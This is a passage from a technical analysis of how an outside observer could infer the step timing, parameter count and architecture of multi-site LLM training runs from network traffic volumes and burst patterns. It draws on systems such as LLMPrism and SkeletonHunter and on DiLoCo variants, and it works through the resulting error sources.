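In synchronous training, delays accumulate because a step cannot begin until the previous one has finished, and the schedule has no slack to recover lost time. *SysOM-AI* (2026) explains that operations such as all-reduce make every participant wait for the slowest one, which therefore sets the step time. The paper calculates that a delay of 0.3 milliseconds per step on one chip wastes more than 70 chip-hours a day in a job with 1,000 chips and 100-millisecond steps.

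The observer's measurement errors, however, do not accumulate. One-second bins blur each start time by about 0.29 seconds, but over 360 cycles this adds less than 1% to the 0.026-second error. Fine bins therefore help separate bursts but make little difference to the precision of the period.

An observer can test which kind of error dominates. *No evidence for synchronization of the solar cycle by a "clock"* (2023) applies a formula from earlier work on variable stars, which gives the expected timing error after x cycles relative to the average period of the whole record:

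u(x) = √(2α² + ε² x (1 − x/M))

α is the size of errors that do not accumulate, ε is the size of those that do, and M is the length of the record in cycles. On a timetable with α = 0.5 seconds, the error is about 0.7 seconds for any x. With ε = 0.5 seconds and 360 cycles of accumulating delays, it rises to 4.7 seconds halfway through the record, then falls because the average period is calculated from the same record, which forces the two ends to match. The paper found that accumulating errors almost entirely explain the timing of the solar cycle. Nobody seems to have published the same test for traffic between training sites.

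Accumulating delays also weaken the periodogram. With s = 0.5 seconds, start times have wandered by about 2.2 seconds after 20 cycles and 5 seconds, or half a period, after 100, so bursts an hour apart no longer line up with a single wave. The observer gets a clearer, though broader, peak by analyzing windows of a few minutes and averaging the results.

The error estimate of 0.026 seconds is too low if neighboring steps share the same delay. Jiang and colleagues cite research in which network congestion accounted for more than 81% of slowdowns in large training jobs, and congestion can last for many steps. If delays came in blocks of 36 equally affected steps, an hour would contain ten independent blocks, and the error would rise to about 0.16 seconds. That is still under 2% of the period, so ordinary variation in step times offers little protection to an operator assessing its own links.

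### Where the method goes wrong

Larger errors arise when the observer measures a real rhythm but mistakes its cause. One step can produce several bursts. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Communication Predictability in LLM Training*, measured the traffic of one chip while training a 145-billion-parameter model and found a regular on-off pattern. Every step had two blocks of communication per micro-batch, one for the forward pass and one for the backward pass. A step may also synchronize its gradients in several all-reduces instead of one.

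The blocks in this measurement included tensor-parallel traffic, which would normally stay inside one machine. A link between pipeline-parallel sites would carry only the transfers between stages, eight in each direction per step if each step has eight micro-batches. An observer who mistook each transfer for a synchronization would overestimate the step rate eightfold. If each step ended with a longer pause or included one burst of a different size, the autocorrelation would have a higher peak at a longer shift, which is the true period. If the transfers are identical and evenly spaced, timing alone can't correct the mistake.

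Overlapping communication with computation causes the opposite problem by filling in the gaps. Li and colleagues found that communication took up to 55% of the step time for one of five models in production jobs on 384 to 1,664 chips. On a slower long-distance link, the share could be much higher. The 20-gigabyte gradient takes 0.4 seconds to send at 400 gigabits per second, 1.6 seconds at 100, and the full 10 seconds at 16. If the sites could overlap the whole exchange with computation, a 16-gigabit link would run constantly at its limit, and the observer would see a flat byte count with no bursts to time.

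Two jobs on one link are easier to tell apart if their periods differ. Suppose one sends a burst every 10 seconds and the other every 12. The gaps between neighboring bursts range from 2 to 10 seconds and average 6, which matches neither job's period. A periodogram separates the two frequencies once the record is considerably longer than a minute, and it is easier to match bursts to jobs if the jobs' bursts differ in size. Two jobs with the same period, however, can look exactly like one job with two bursts per step.

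Coarse counters can produce a convincing but false period. To detect a rhythm reliably, the observer needs at least two readings per cycle, and preferably many more. If a counter reports every 8 seconds and the bursts come every 10, each reading covers four fifths of a cycle. The readings then repeat every 40 seconds, and both autocorrelation and the periodogram will show a false 40-second period. Taking readings at a different spacing would expose the error, because the false period would change.

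With local-update training, the observer may measure the synchronization interval perfectly and still not know the step rate. The interval is the step time multiplied by H, the number of local steps, and the traffic between bursts reveals neither. A 300-second interval could mean 100 steps of 3 seconds or 30 steps of 10 seconds, using the two values of H that Douillard and colleagues tested for DiLoCo. An observer who knows the common settings can narrow the possibilities but still can't tell which is correct. Streaming DiLoCo sends several fragments in each interval, so the observer may also mistake the spacing between fragments for the whole interval. In Decoupled DiLoCo, each learner sends a small progress message at every step, and the observer could measure the step time from these messages if they can be distinguished from other traffic.

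### Reconstructing training steps from flow records

LLMPrism, a diagnostic system by Jiang and colleagues at the Chinese University of Hong Kong and Huawei Cloud, is the closest demonstration that training steps can be identified from network records. It has run since October 2024 on a platform that serves hundreds of internal users and partner organizations. Switches copy parts of the packets to a separate server, which supplies the flow records without slowing training.

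LLMPrism first works out which chips belong to the same job. It groups two chips if they exchange a flow within a short window, such as one minute, and merges groups that share a chip. This can leave one job split into several groups, because the switches don't record traffic inside a machine. LLMPrism therefore also merges groups that occupy exactly the same set of machines, though this would wrongly combine two separate jobs that shared all their machines. In a cluster of 2,880 chips, it found 19 jobs from one minute of records, and the researchers checked the result by hand with the internal customers.

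Next, LLMPrism divides the traffic between each communicating pair of chips into steps. Gaps between flows are much shorter within a step than between steps, so the system applies Bayesian change-point detection to the gaps and marks a boundary when the probability of a change exceeds 0.95. It then counts the distinct flow sizes in each step and classifies the pair as pipeline-parallel if the most common count is one, or data-parallel otherwise.

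A refinement step uses the structure of data-parallel groups to correct mistakes. If chip A exchanges gradients with B, and B with C, all three hold copies of the same part of the model, so any traffic between A and C must also be data-parallel, even if lost or incomplete records make it look like pipeline traffic.

The researchers tested LLMPrism on five jobs of 1,024 chips each with known settings. With one minute of flow records, it classified 100% of pairs correctly. Without refinement, accuracy was 96.00% with one minute of records, 97.93% with three, 98.03% with five and 99.61% with ten. The jobs covered different models and several optimization methods, but all came from internal customers.

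LLMPrism finally builds a timeline for each chip by treating the end of the data-parallel flows as the end of a step. The researchers tested this on a 1,024-chip job that they set up themselves, comparing the timeline with training logs and the output of PyTorch Profiler, a tool that records operations on the training machines. They report an error within 0.3% but do not explain how they measured it. This is good evidence that communication marks the steps accurately, though it comes from a single job.

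These accuracies do not carry over to a site-to-site tunnel, which hides the chip addresses and flow sizes that LLMPrism used. An observer outside the tunnel can still apply change-point detection to the merged byte count, but must find the gaps between steps in the mixed traffic of thousands of chips, a harder task that LLMPrism did not attempt.

### Inferring structure from traffic regularity

*SkeletonHunter* (Liu, Qian and colleagues, 2025) used less detailed data. It describes a system built at Alibaba Cloud, which has more than 40,000 chips for customers who train models in containers, isolated software environments that share physical machines. The system looks for network failures by sending test messages between containers. Testing every possible path takes too long, so the system infers which paths the training job uses.

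SkeletonHunter starts with the throughput of each network card. In a typical container, the cards' traffic peaked periodically, with little or none in between, and the paper gives about 30 seconds as the usual length of a training round. The provider read the throughput once per second, which showed the period of the bursts but not their height. The readings peaked at 15 gigabits per second, while the true peaks were close to the cards' full speed. A 200-gigabit card would produce such a reading if it sent at full speed for 75 milliseconds of that second.

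The system converts each card's readings into frequencies with a short-time Fourier transform, which calculates a spectrum for each short window of time. Liu and colleagues also tried wavelets and an ordinary discrete Fourier transform, but chose the short-time version because it captures changes over time with the least computation.

Cards that do the same job in different copies of the model have similar spectra, so a clustering algorithm groups them. The groups must be nearly equal in size, their typical size must divide the total number of cards evenly, and no group may contain two cards from the same machine. The group size gives the number of data-parallel copies, and dividing the total number of cards by it gives the number of cards per copy. In the paper's example of 512 chips, each of the eight copies uses 64 chips, split into eight pipeline stages of eight chips. The same burst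 appears earlier in one stage than in the next, which gives the order of the stages.

In the 512-chip example, the inferred structure reduced the number of destinations each card had to test from the 64 on a simpler list to nine. With 2,048 cards, testing every path took 2,034 seconds per round. The simpler list cut this to about 241 seconds, and the inferred structure cut it to about 25, which is shorter than a typical training round.

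Between March and August 2024, SkeletonHunter detected 4,816 network failures. Of its alarms, 98.2% were real (precision), and it caught 99.3% of the known failures (recall). It located the faulty components with 95.7% accuracy. The paper gives no comparable figure for the structure it inferred, which could contain some errors, such as a few unnecessary paths, and still produce a useful test list. Liu and colleagues also relied on users' feedback to identify missed failures, so the recall excludes any that nobody reported.

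The main obstacle for an observer between sites is that SkeletonHunter compares a separate series for each network card, while a tunnel combines them into one. An observer who can watch several links might still see the time shift between pipeline stages. When three sites form a pipeline, the transfer from the first to the second should come before the transfer from the second to the third. Liu and colleagues warn that even inside the data center, the inference can fail when customers are only debugging their software or divide the work in new ways. They suggest checking the inferred structure against the actual bursts before relying on it.

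## Estimating the parameter count from the bytes exchanged

An observer who can separate one synchronization from the next can estimate the model's parameter count from the total bytes in each, because a full update has one entry per parameter. The estimate also depends on the number of sites, the number of bytes per entry and the share of the model that the sites exchange at a time. The observer can usually measure the bytes well but has to guess at least some of these other values.

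### The volume formula

Suppose K sites average their updates with a ring all-reduce. The model has P parameters, each entry takes b bytes, and f is the share of the model that the sites exchange (1 for the whole model). Each site's list is M = P × b × f bytes long. In each of the ring's two passes, a site sends K − 1 pieces of M/K bytes, for a total of

V = 2(K − 1)/K × P × b × f

V equals M with two sites, 1.5 M with four and 1.75 M with eight. Solving for P gives

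P = K × V / (2(K − 1) × b × f)

If four sites each send 30 gigabytes per synchronization, and they exchange the whole model at two bytes per entry, then P = 4 × 30 billion / (2 × 3 × 2) = 10 billion parameters.

V covers only one direction, so an observer who adds both directions doubles the estimate. V also equals the average data rate multiplied by the synchronization interval, so the observer can calculate it without seeing individual bursts. In the earlier example of a five-minute counter, an observer who knew the interval from another source could calculate the burst's size of 20 gigabytes from the average rate.

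*The Life of a Token* (Avesani, Gu et al., 2026) derives the same formula for chips inside a data center. It also shows that a tree-shaped all-reduce, in which updates flow to a root and the result flows back, moves the same total. The tree spreads the load unevenly, however, so a site at its edge sends only M. *Bandwidth Optimal Pipeline Schedule for Collective Communication* (2023) cites a theorem by Patarasuk and Yuan that in any exact all-reduce among N participants, at least one must send 2(N − 1)/N times the length of the list. An observer who sees every site's link can therefore apply the formula to the busiest one. For a given b and f, the resulting estimate may be too high but cannot be too low.

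The bytes in a burst are a better guide to parameter count than its duration, because slow machines and software delays stretch a burst without adding bytes. Avesani and colleagues trained a small GPT-2 model on a cluster of up to seven machines with 10-gigabit links and used packet captures to find the bursts. The all-reduce took 170 milliseconds with two machines, 250 with four and 340 with seven. At the two-machine data rate, the formula predicts 255 milliseconds with four machines and 291 with seven. The seven-machine burst took 17% longer than predicted, so an observer who inferred the model's size from that duration would overestimate it by 17%. The researchers caution against applying their absolute figures to modern clusters, and the experiment did not cover long-distance links.

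*FLARE* (Shuvo, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) and *FLINT* (Shuvo, Ashik and Hossain, 2026), two studies of federated learning on small wireless testbeds, rely on the same proportionality and put an update at about four bytes per trainable parameter. Both aimed to recognize the type of model rather than estimate its size.

### Variants of the exchange

Some systems use a hub instead of a ring. *PowerScale* (2026) describes training systems in which every site exchanges its update directly with one central aggregator in each round. Each site then sends P × b × f bytes, regardless of the number of sites. This equals the ring figure when there are two sites, but with eight, an observer who wrongly applied the ring formula to an ordinary site's link would underestimate the parameter count by 43%. If one of the eight sites hosted the hub, its link would carry seven updates each way, and the ring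 formula would give four times the true count.

The two halves of the exchange can also use different precision. *GeoFP8* (2026) explains that systems often implement an all-reduce as a reduce-scatter, which leaves each participant with the total for one piece, followed by an all-gather, which distributes the pieces. If the sites send gradients in the first half and updated weights (the parameters themselves) in the second, the formula becomes

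V = (K − 1)/K × P × f × (b_g + b_w)

where b_g and b_w are the bytes per gradient entry and per weight. With 32-bit gradients and 16-bit weights, the exchange averages three bytes per parameter. In a ring, both halves travel in both directions, so the byte count shows only the sum. With a hub, gradients travel inward and weights outward. A site that sent 4-bit updates and received 16-bit weights would receive four times as much as it sent, which would give away the ratio of the two precisions but not their actual values.

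Operators can also save memory by having each participant store only part of the parameters and fetch the rest when needed. The best-known version, ZeRO-3, generates about 1.5 times the traffic of ordinary data-parallel training, according to Avesani and colleagues. If an operator split the parameters between sites this way, the model would look about 50% larger than it is. The extra transfers would cross the slowest link, so most operators would presumably use this technique only within a single site.

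The formula assumes that each site sums its own gradients before sending anything. If a site runs n copies of the model and each copy sends its own gradient to the other site, the link carries n times as much traffic and the observer's estimate is n times too high. A single ring through all the copies at both sites inflates the estimate less, because it adds gradients as they pass. It needs just under twice the traffic of an exchange that sums within each site first.

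Developers sometimes have a reason to send gradients unsummed. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on two models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, describes an exchange in which each chip receives the raw 16-bit gradients from the others and adds them at 32-bit precision. This avoids the rounding errors that build up when hardware adds low-precision numbers one after another. Inside a data center, the method sends no more bytes per chip than a ring. Between two sites with n copies each, it would send n times as much gradient traffic over the link as summing locally first, so an operator that pays for long-distance capacity has a strong incentive to sum first.

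### Four readings of one measurement

Imagine that two sites each send 800 gigabytes to the other every 10 seconds. The average rate is 640 gigabits per second in each direction. With K = 2 and f = 1, the formula reduces to P = V/b, and the observer can calculate a size for each common precision:

- at 32 bits (4 bytes), 200 billion parameters
- at 16 bits (2 bytes), 400 billion
- at 8 bits (1 byte), 800 billion
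- at 4 bits (half a byte), 1.6 trillion

The byte count fits all four equally well, and developers have tried each of these precisions. *Scalable Pretraining of Large Mixture of Experts Language Models* (2026) reports a training run on the Aurora supercomputer that combined gradients at 16 bits, although the recipe it otherwise followed used 32. *GeoFP8* compresses gradients to 8 bits. *Democratizing LLM Training with the Edge* (2026) describes an experiment across university and cloud sites that trained a model with about 1 billion parameters, synchronized every 20 minutes and reduced its 32-bit values to 8 bits before sending them. At one byte per parameter, each update would be about a gigabyte. An observer who assumed the values were sent at their original 32 bits would estimate that the model had 250 million parameters.

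The evidence that 4 bits per parameter are enough comes from local-update methods such as Streaming DiLoCo, which send outer gradients, so 4 bits are less certain to work when sites synchronize at every step. *GeoMesh* (2026) compresses updates further, to their signs, in geographically distributed training. A sign needs only one bit, so 800 gigabytes would correspond to 6.4 trillion parameters. However, 1-bit outer gradients worked badly in the Decoupled DiLoCo experiments.

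### Checking the candidates against computing power

An observer who knows roughly how much computing power the sites have can test each candidate. Announcements, chip purchases or a site's electricity supply might give an estimate. Training takes about 6 FLOP (floating-point operations, meaning single additions or multiplications) per parameter per token: about two to make a prediction and four to calculate the gradient. If C is the useful computing power of all sites together and T the time between synchronizations, the number of tokens they process in that time is

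D = C × T / (6 × P)

Suppose the two sites together perform 4×10^19 useful FLOP per second, which would take 40,000 chips performing 10^15 each. In 10 seconds they perform 4×10^20 FLOP. Dividing this by 6 and by each candidate size gives the third column below. The last column extends the calculation to a 60-day run. The table assumes that the model is dense, meaning that every token passes through all the parameters, and that the sites synchronize at every step.

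| Bits per entry | Parameters | Tokens per step | Tokens in 60 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 200 billion | 333 million | 173 trillion |
| 16 | 400 billion | 167 million | 86 trillion |
| 8 | 800 billion | 83 million | 43 trillion |
| 4 | 1.6 trillion | 42 million | 22 trillion |

The number of tokens per step is the batch size, which some developers publish. DeepSeek trained the smaller of its V4 models with batches of 75.5 million tokens for most of the run, and the larger one with at most 94.4 million. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) describes a run that reached about 25 million, and the Aurora run used 6.3 million. The 8-bit and 4-bit candidates would need batches within this range. The 16-bit candidate would need batches 1.8 times as large as DeepSeek's largest, and the 32-bit candidate 3.5 times as large.

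The length of the run supports the same conclusion. DeepSeek trained its larger V4 model on 33 trillion tokens, and *K2-Horizon* (2026) reports 22 trillion for four of its models. A total of 173 trillion would be far above both. But both columns depend on the same estimate of computing power, so they are not independent evidence.

That estimate is a serious weakness because neighboring candidates differ by only a factor of two in both parameter count and batch size. If the sites had half the assumed computing power, the 16-bit candidate would need 83 million tokens per step and would look as plausible as the 8-bit one does now. Chips spend only part of their time on useful arithmetic, and an outsider has to guess that share. An observer who assumed 40% of peak speed when the real figure was 25% would overestimate C by 60%.

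Published batch sizes do not set a firm upper limit either. Developers avoid very large batches because, past a certain size, extra tokens improve each step too little to justify the computation. That size depends partly on the optimizer. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (Khona, Vavre et al., 2026) compared AdamW, the most common optimizer, with two newer ones, Muon and SOAP. At batches of up to 100 million tokens, training with Muon or SOAP stayed stable and maintained its quality, while training with AdamW got worse. A limit inferred from older AdamW runs would therefore be too low for a run that uses Muon, as both DeepSeek-V4 models mostly did. A batch of 167 million tokens is less than twice the largest the paper tested, and its results do not rule it out.

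Batch size can also change a great deal during a run, while the bytes per synchronization stay the same. In the Olmo-core run, it rose in seven stages from about 1 million to 25 million tokens. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) reports that a dense model with 8.59 billion parameters went from 512 to 2,048 text sequences per batch between two phases of training. An observer who compares a batch size measured early in training with another developer's final batch size may reject the right candidate.

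The comparison is weaker still because the largest published batches come from models that are not dense.

### Total and active parameters

A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model replaces part of each layer with many alternative blocks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. Its active parameters, the ones that process a given token, are a small fraction of the total. The amount of computation depends on the active parameters, but the synchronization traffic depends on the total, because a batch of millions of tokens normally reaches every expert, so all of them need updating.

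The Aurora project has a dense model with 1.3 billion parameters and an MoE model with 6.9 billion, of which 1.3 billion are active. The two need about the same computation per token, but at equal precision a full synchronization of the MoE model would take 5.3 times as many bytes. Larger models often have higher ratios of total to active parameters. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) gives 688 billion total and 33 billion active parameters, a ratio of 21. DeepSeek's larger V4 model has 1.6 trillion total and 49 billion active, a ratio of 33.

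The volume formula still gives the right total parameter count for an MoE model as long as each site holds all the experts. However, estimating the computation needed and checking the batch size both require the number of active parameters in place of P. An observer cannot get that number from the traffic volume.

Suppose the 800-gigabyte exchange belongs to an MoE model with 1.6 trillion total and 49 billion active parameters, sent at 4 bits. The sites would process about 1.36 billion tokens in 10 seconds, more than 14 times DeepSeek's largest batch. If the observer is sure that the sites synchronize at every step and trusts the estimate of computing power, such a large batch is a good argument against this model. But the same traffic could come from local-update training. With 14 local steps of about 0.7 seconds each, every step would process about 97 million tokens, which is close to a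 published batch size.

The calculation gives the number of tokens processed between synchronizations, which equals the batch size only if there is one step per synchronization. Local steps can also make the dense candidates plausible. With two steps per synchronization, the 16-bit candidate drops from 167 million tokens per step to 83 million, and with four, the 32-bit candidate also drops to 83 million. An observer who can't tell data-parallel from local-update training therefore can't use this check to determine the precision.

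MoE models may also tolerate larger batches than dense ones. Khona and colleagues point out that if the router picks 8 of 256 experts for each token, an average expert receives only about 3% of the batch, or about 3 million tokens from a batch of 100 million. The parts of the model that all experts share still process the whole batch, which limits the advantage. Even so, DeepSeek's batch sizes are a poor guide to those of a dense model with 400 or 800 billion parameters.

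### What breaks the estimate

The largest errors arise when the sites exchange far fewer values than the model has parameters. This happens in adapter training, where a developer freezes the model and trains small additional matrices. *Democratizing LLM Training with the Edge* describes one such method, LoRA, in which the server collects and distributes only two matrices, A and B, for each part of the model that it adapts. Their product corrects the frozen weights. If the frozen matrix has 8,192 rows and columns, it has 67 million entries, while A and B with an inner dimension of 16 have 262,144 in total. An observer who mistook this for ordinary training would underestimate the parameter count by a factor of 256. Developers use adapters mainly to adjust finished models, so a run that lasts for months is unlikely to be adapter training.

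The same paper considers updates that consist of only a random number generator's seed and a single slope. Each site can regenerate the update's direction from the seed, so the message would be equally short for every model and its size wouldn't reveal the parameter count.

Sparse updates leave out the smaller entries. If the sites send only the largest 1% of entries, with 16 bits for each value and 32 bits for its position, they use 0.06 bytes per parameter instead of the 2 bytes of a full 16-bit update. An observer who assumed a full update would estimate a parameter count 33 times too low. Mistaking one of eight Streaming DiLoCo fragments for the whole model would make the estimate eight times too low, and the same mistake with Decoupled DiLoCo would make it about 24 times too low. Fragments are easier to correct for than sparsity, because the observer can add up a whole cycle of them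 after finding where the cycle repeats.

Variable-length compression gives common values shorter codes without losing information. The burst size then depends on the values and changes from one synchronization to the next, which could alert an observer to the compression. The low-order digits of gradients look almost random and compress poorly, so the saving for a full gradient is probably tens of percent at most.

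Overhead has the opposite effect and inflates the estimate. Avesani and colleagues put it at a few percent for large transfers in favorable conditions and note that it depends on packet size, encapsulation and retransmissions. If headers and encryption fields take up 110 bytes per packet, they make up about 7% of a 1,500-byte packet but only 1.2% of a 9,000-byte one. The observer can see the packet sizes and subtract most of this overhead. Retransmissions are harder to remove because a tunnel encrypts a resent packet as if it were new. Systems may also pad groups of parameters so that every chip handles an equal amount, which would add to the traffic if the sites exchanged the padding. DeepSeek reports that such padding usually adds less than 10% to memory use for the parts of the model outside the experts.

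The table ranks these errors roughly by size, using the examples above. The order would change with other settings.

| Source of error | Effect on the estimated parameter count | Kind of error |
|---|---|---|
| Adapters mistaken for full training | 256 times too low | Interpretation |
| Sparse updates mistaken for full ones | 33 times too low | Interpretation |
| One fragment mistaken for the whole model | 8 to 24 times too low | Interpretation |
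| Gradients from n copies not summed within a site | Up to n times too high | Interpretation |
| Wrong precision, between 4 and 32 bits | Up to 8 times too high or too low | Interpretation |
| Hub mistaken for a ring, with eight sites | 43% too low, or 4 times too high on the hub's link | Interpretation |
| Traffic on wavelengths the observer can't see | Too low by the missing share | Measurement |
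| Parameters split between sites | 50% too high | Interpretation |
| Variable-length compression | Probably tens of percent too low | Interpretation |
| Padding between chips | Up to about 10% too high | Interpretation |
| Headers and retransmissions | A few percent too high | Measurement |
| Fluctuating background traffic | A few percent per burst, less after averaging | Measurement |

Missing a wavelength is the one measurement problem that can ruin an estimate. The exchange in the example averages 640 gigabits per second, so it would need at least two 400-gigabit wavelengths. If an observer captured only one of two equally loaded wavelengths, every candidate parameter count would come out half as large. If the captured wavelength were constantly full, the observer would at least have reason to suspect more traffic on other wavelengths.

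When the observer sees the whole link, measurement error is small. If background traffic disturbs each burst by 5% at random, averaging the 360 synchronizations in an hour reduces the error to under 0.3%. An imperfect correction for headers and retransmissions might leave an uncertainty of 3%. The 16-bit candidate would then be between 388 and 412 billion parameters, but the 8-bit candidate would still be twice as large. Months of more recording would narrow each range, but the observer still couldn't tell which one is right.

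A 3% error hardly matters for most purposes. *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (2026), which estimates size from a model's answers instead of its traffic, says that the difference between 30 and 32 billion parameters is of little consequence and that the differences that matter in practice are 40%, 60% and more. Measurement error on a fully visible link is well below 40%, but choosing the wrong precision by one step doubles or halves the estimate.

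An operator can apply the same test to its own links by calculating V from its real settings, listing the other combinations of P, b, f and K that would produce the same V, and crossing out those that its public statements rule out. A technical report that gives the precision of the exchanged gradients, as DeepSeek's does for its experts, removes most of the eightfold ambiguity for anyone who expects the developer's next run to use the same method.

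## Recognizing the architecture from the shape of the traffic

A model's architecture is the design of its calculations, including the type and number of its layers and how they connect. Models with the same parameter count can have very different architectures, so an observer who has estimated the count still knows little about the design. The observer can use knowledge of how training systems work to calculate what a transfer of a given size might contain, or can use recorded traffic from known models to train a classifier, a program that learns from labeled examples, to recognize similar traffic.

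Nearly all large language models today are Transformers. Each Transformer layer has an attention step, which lets a token draw on other tokens in the text, followed by a feed-forward step, which processes each token separately. Between layers, a list of numbers represents each token. The length of this list is the model's width, or hidden size.

### Pipeline transfers

The multi-site runs that developers have described used data parallelism or a variant of it. However, *CrossPipe* (Chen, Kubicek and colleagues, 2025) argues that pipeline parallelism is generally the better choice between data centers, especially for mixture-of-experts models, whose experts add to data-parallel traffic but not to pipeline traffic. *GeoPipe* (2025) also favors pipeline parallelism for distant sites, partly because its transfers have a predictable volume, which would also help an observer.

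The size of one pipeline transfer is

S = m × L × w × b

where m is the number of text sequences in a micro-batch, L is the length of each sequence in tokens, w is the width and b is the number of bytes per value. *An Efficient, Reliable and Observable Collective Communication Library* (2025) gives this formula and an example with four sequences of 2,048 tokens, a width of 8,192 and two bytes per value. The transfer is then 4 × 2,048 × 8,192 × 2 = 134,217,728 bytes, or about 134 megabytes. The gradients that come back for the same micro-batch contain equally many values, according to *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (2021).

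An observer sees only the product. All of these combinations give exactly 134,217,728 bytes:

| Sequences per micro-batch | Tokens per sequence | Width | Bytes per value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2,048 | 8,192 | 2 |
| 1 | 8,192 | 8,192 | 2 |
| 1 | 4,096 | 16,384 | 2 |
| 4 | 4,096 | 4,096 | 2 |
| 8 | 4,096 | 4,096 | 1 |

In Chen and colleagues' list of published models, Mistral 7B has a width of 4,096 and Llama 3 405B has a width of 16,384. The same transfer could therefore come from either model, even though their parameter counts differ by a factor of 56.

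Even the correct width would not reveal the parameter count. Mistral 7B and the mixture-of-experts model Mixtral 8x7B both have a width of 4,096, so their pipeline transfers would be identical in size at the same settings. However, Mistral 7B has 7.24 billion parameters and Mixtral 8x7B has 46.7 billion. DeepSeek V3 has more parameters than Llama 3 405B, yet it would send less than half as many values per token because its width is only 7,168.

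An observer can rule out some combinations because developers tend to choose round numbers. Suppose the observer is confident that the values take two bytes and the sequences contain 4,096 tokens. A model with a width of 7,168 would send transfers of 59, 117 or 176 megabytes, depending on whether the micro-batch held one, two or three sequences. None is within 10% of 134 megabytes, so a measurement accurate to 3% would exclude this width. Developers often publish the sequence length, but Avesani and colleagues note that technical reports often omit or inconsistently describe how the work was divided among chips.

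### How transfers combine on the link

The formula describes one copy of the model, but large runs train many copies in parallel. Chen and colleagues express the volume between sites as sequence length × width × number of copies. For Llama 3 405B, they give 128 copies and sequences of 8,192 tokens. If each copy sent one sequence at two bytes per value, the link would carry 34.4 gigabytes. If all the copies sent at about the same time through one tunnel, the observer would see a single burst of that size and also have to guess the number of copies.

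Tensor parallelism can add another unknown factor. Several chips may hold the same intermediate result, and if each sends it, the link carries several copies. *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (2024) describes a way to avoid this, in which each chip sends a different piece and the receiving chips reassemble them. With eight chips, sending full copies produces eight times as much traffic as sending pieces. As with unsummed gradients, the cost of long-distance capacity gives operators a reason to remove the duplicates.

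The observer also needs fine timing to measure transfers separately. At 200 gigabits per second, a 134-megabyte transfer lasts 5.4 milliseconds. On links between cloud regions, where Chen and colleagues measured 1.4 to 5.0 gigabits per second, it would last about 0.2 to 0.8 seconds, so a counter read once per second would still show only the average rate.

### A size estimate from the average rate

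The average rate is useful because it removes several unknowns. Over a full step, the micro-batches of all the copies add up to the batch, so the link carries one list of w values in each direction for every token in the batch. The observer doesn't need to know how the operator divided the batch. As in the earlier batch-size check, sites with a total useful computing power of C process C / (6 × P) tokens per second, where P is the parameter count. The average rate in one direction is therefore

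R = C × w × b / (6 × P)

which gives

P / w = C × b / (6 × R)

Suppose the sites perform 4×10^18 useful FLOP per second and the link carries an average of 54 gigabytes per second in each direction, at two bytes per value. The ratio of parameters to width is then about 25 million. Chen and colleagues list ratios of 1.77 million, 6.41 million and 24.8 million for the dense models Mistral 7B, Qwen2.5 32B and Llama 3 405B, respectively. A dense model with a ratio of 25 million would probably have hundreds of billions of parameters.

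This method follows from the formulas and does not appear to have been tested. It depends on the same uncertain estimate of computing power as that check. Based on the trend across those three dense models, a twofold error in the ratio causes roughly a threefold error in the parameter count. For a mixture-of-experts model, P counts only the active parameters, so the result can be far below the total parameter count.

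The calculation also assumes that each token crosses the link once in the forward pass. In some schedules that Chen and colleagues analyze, each site holds several separate groups of layers, and a micro-batch can cross the link more than once. If it crossed twice, the link would carry twice as many values, and the observer would calculate half the true ratio.

Pipeline traffic does not directly show the number of layers. The wait between the first forward transfer and the first returning gradient includes the later site's work on that micro-batch and the travel time both ways. If the observer knew the schedule, this wait could suggest how the work was split between the sites. But a site with a few wide layers could take as long to process a micro-batch as one with many narrow layers.

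### Gradients sent layer by layer

Data-parallel traffic can reveal more about the design if the sites exchange gradients in several groups instead of one. The backward pass, which calculates the gradients, starts with the last layer and ends with the first, so a system can send the gradients of the last layers while the chips are still working on earlier ones. In Chen and colleagues' model of training, the exchange for each group of layers can start as soon as that group has processed the last micro-batch.

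If every layer had its own burst, the observer could count the layers. The size of each burst would also suggest the width. In the classic Transformer design, the attention step has 4w² parameters and the feed-forward step has 8w², for a total of 12w² per layer, apart from a few small terms. At b bytes per entry, a layer's gradient takes up 12 × w² × b bytes. Between two sites, where each sends about one full gradient, the width is

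w = √(V_layer / (12 × b))

where V_layer is the number of bytes sent in one direction for that layer. With a width of 8,192 and two bytes per entry, each layer has 805 million parameters and sends 1.61 gigabytes. Because the formula takes a square root, a 3% error in the byte count produces an error of only about 1.5% in the width.

The square root also reduces the error from assuming the wrong precision. An observer would calculate a width of 11,585 by assuming one byte per entry, or 5,793 by assuming four. The widths in the list by Chen and colleagues are all multiples of 1,024, and neither result is within 2% of such a multiple. This would favor two bytes, though developers can choose other widths. The factor of 12 also varies between designs, and a layer with many experts can be many times larger than the formula predicts.

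Layer bursts would often be hard to separate in practice. Suppose the model has 32 such layers, the link carries 400 gigabits per second and each step takes 10 seconds, two thirds of it in the backward pass. If the step processes the whole batch at once, a layer finishes about every 0.21 seconds and its gradient takes 0.03 seconds to send, which leaves clear gaps between bursts. But if the system splits the batch into eight micro-batches and exchanges only the summed gradients, they all become ready during the last micro-batch, one every 0.026 seconds. The link is then still sending one gradient when the next is ready, so the observer would see one long burst.

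Training software can also group gradients by size instead of by layer. A group may then contain one and a half layers, and the burst size would reflect a software setting, not the model's width. An observer who mistook these groups for layers would get both the depth and the width wrong.

With a single summed exchange, the observer learns only the total size. In the example, that would be 51.5 gigabytes, or 25.8 billion parameters at two bytes each. A model with four times as many layers (128) and half the width (4,096) would send exactly as much, since halving the width cuts each layer to a quarter of its size. A mixture-of-experts model with the same total would also look the same. The gradient of an attention parameter takes up as many bytes as that of a feed-forward parameter, so the observer can't tell from the size what the parameters do.

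Local-update methods that send fragments are an intermediate case. An observer who counted eight three-layer fragments in each Streaming DiLoCo cycle could infer that the model has 24 layers. Decoupled DiLoCo's balanced fragments hide the layer boundaries, but the size of its separate embedding fragment is vocabulary × width × bytes per value, where the vocabulary is the number of different tokens the model uses. If the vocabulary were 128,000 and the fragment took up 524 megabytes at 4 bits per value, the width would be 8,192. An observer could get the vocabulary size from the developer's tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, if the developer had published it.

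### Experts at different sites

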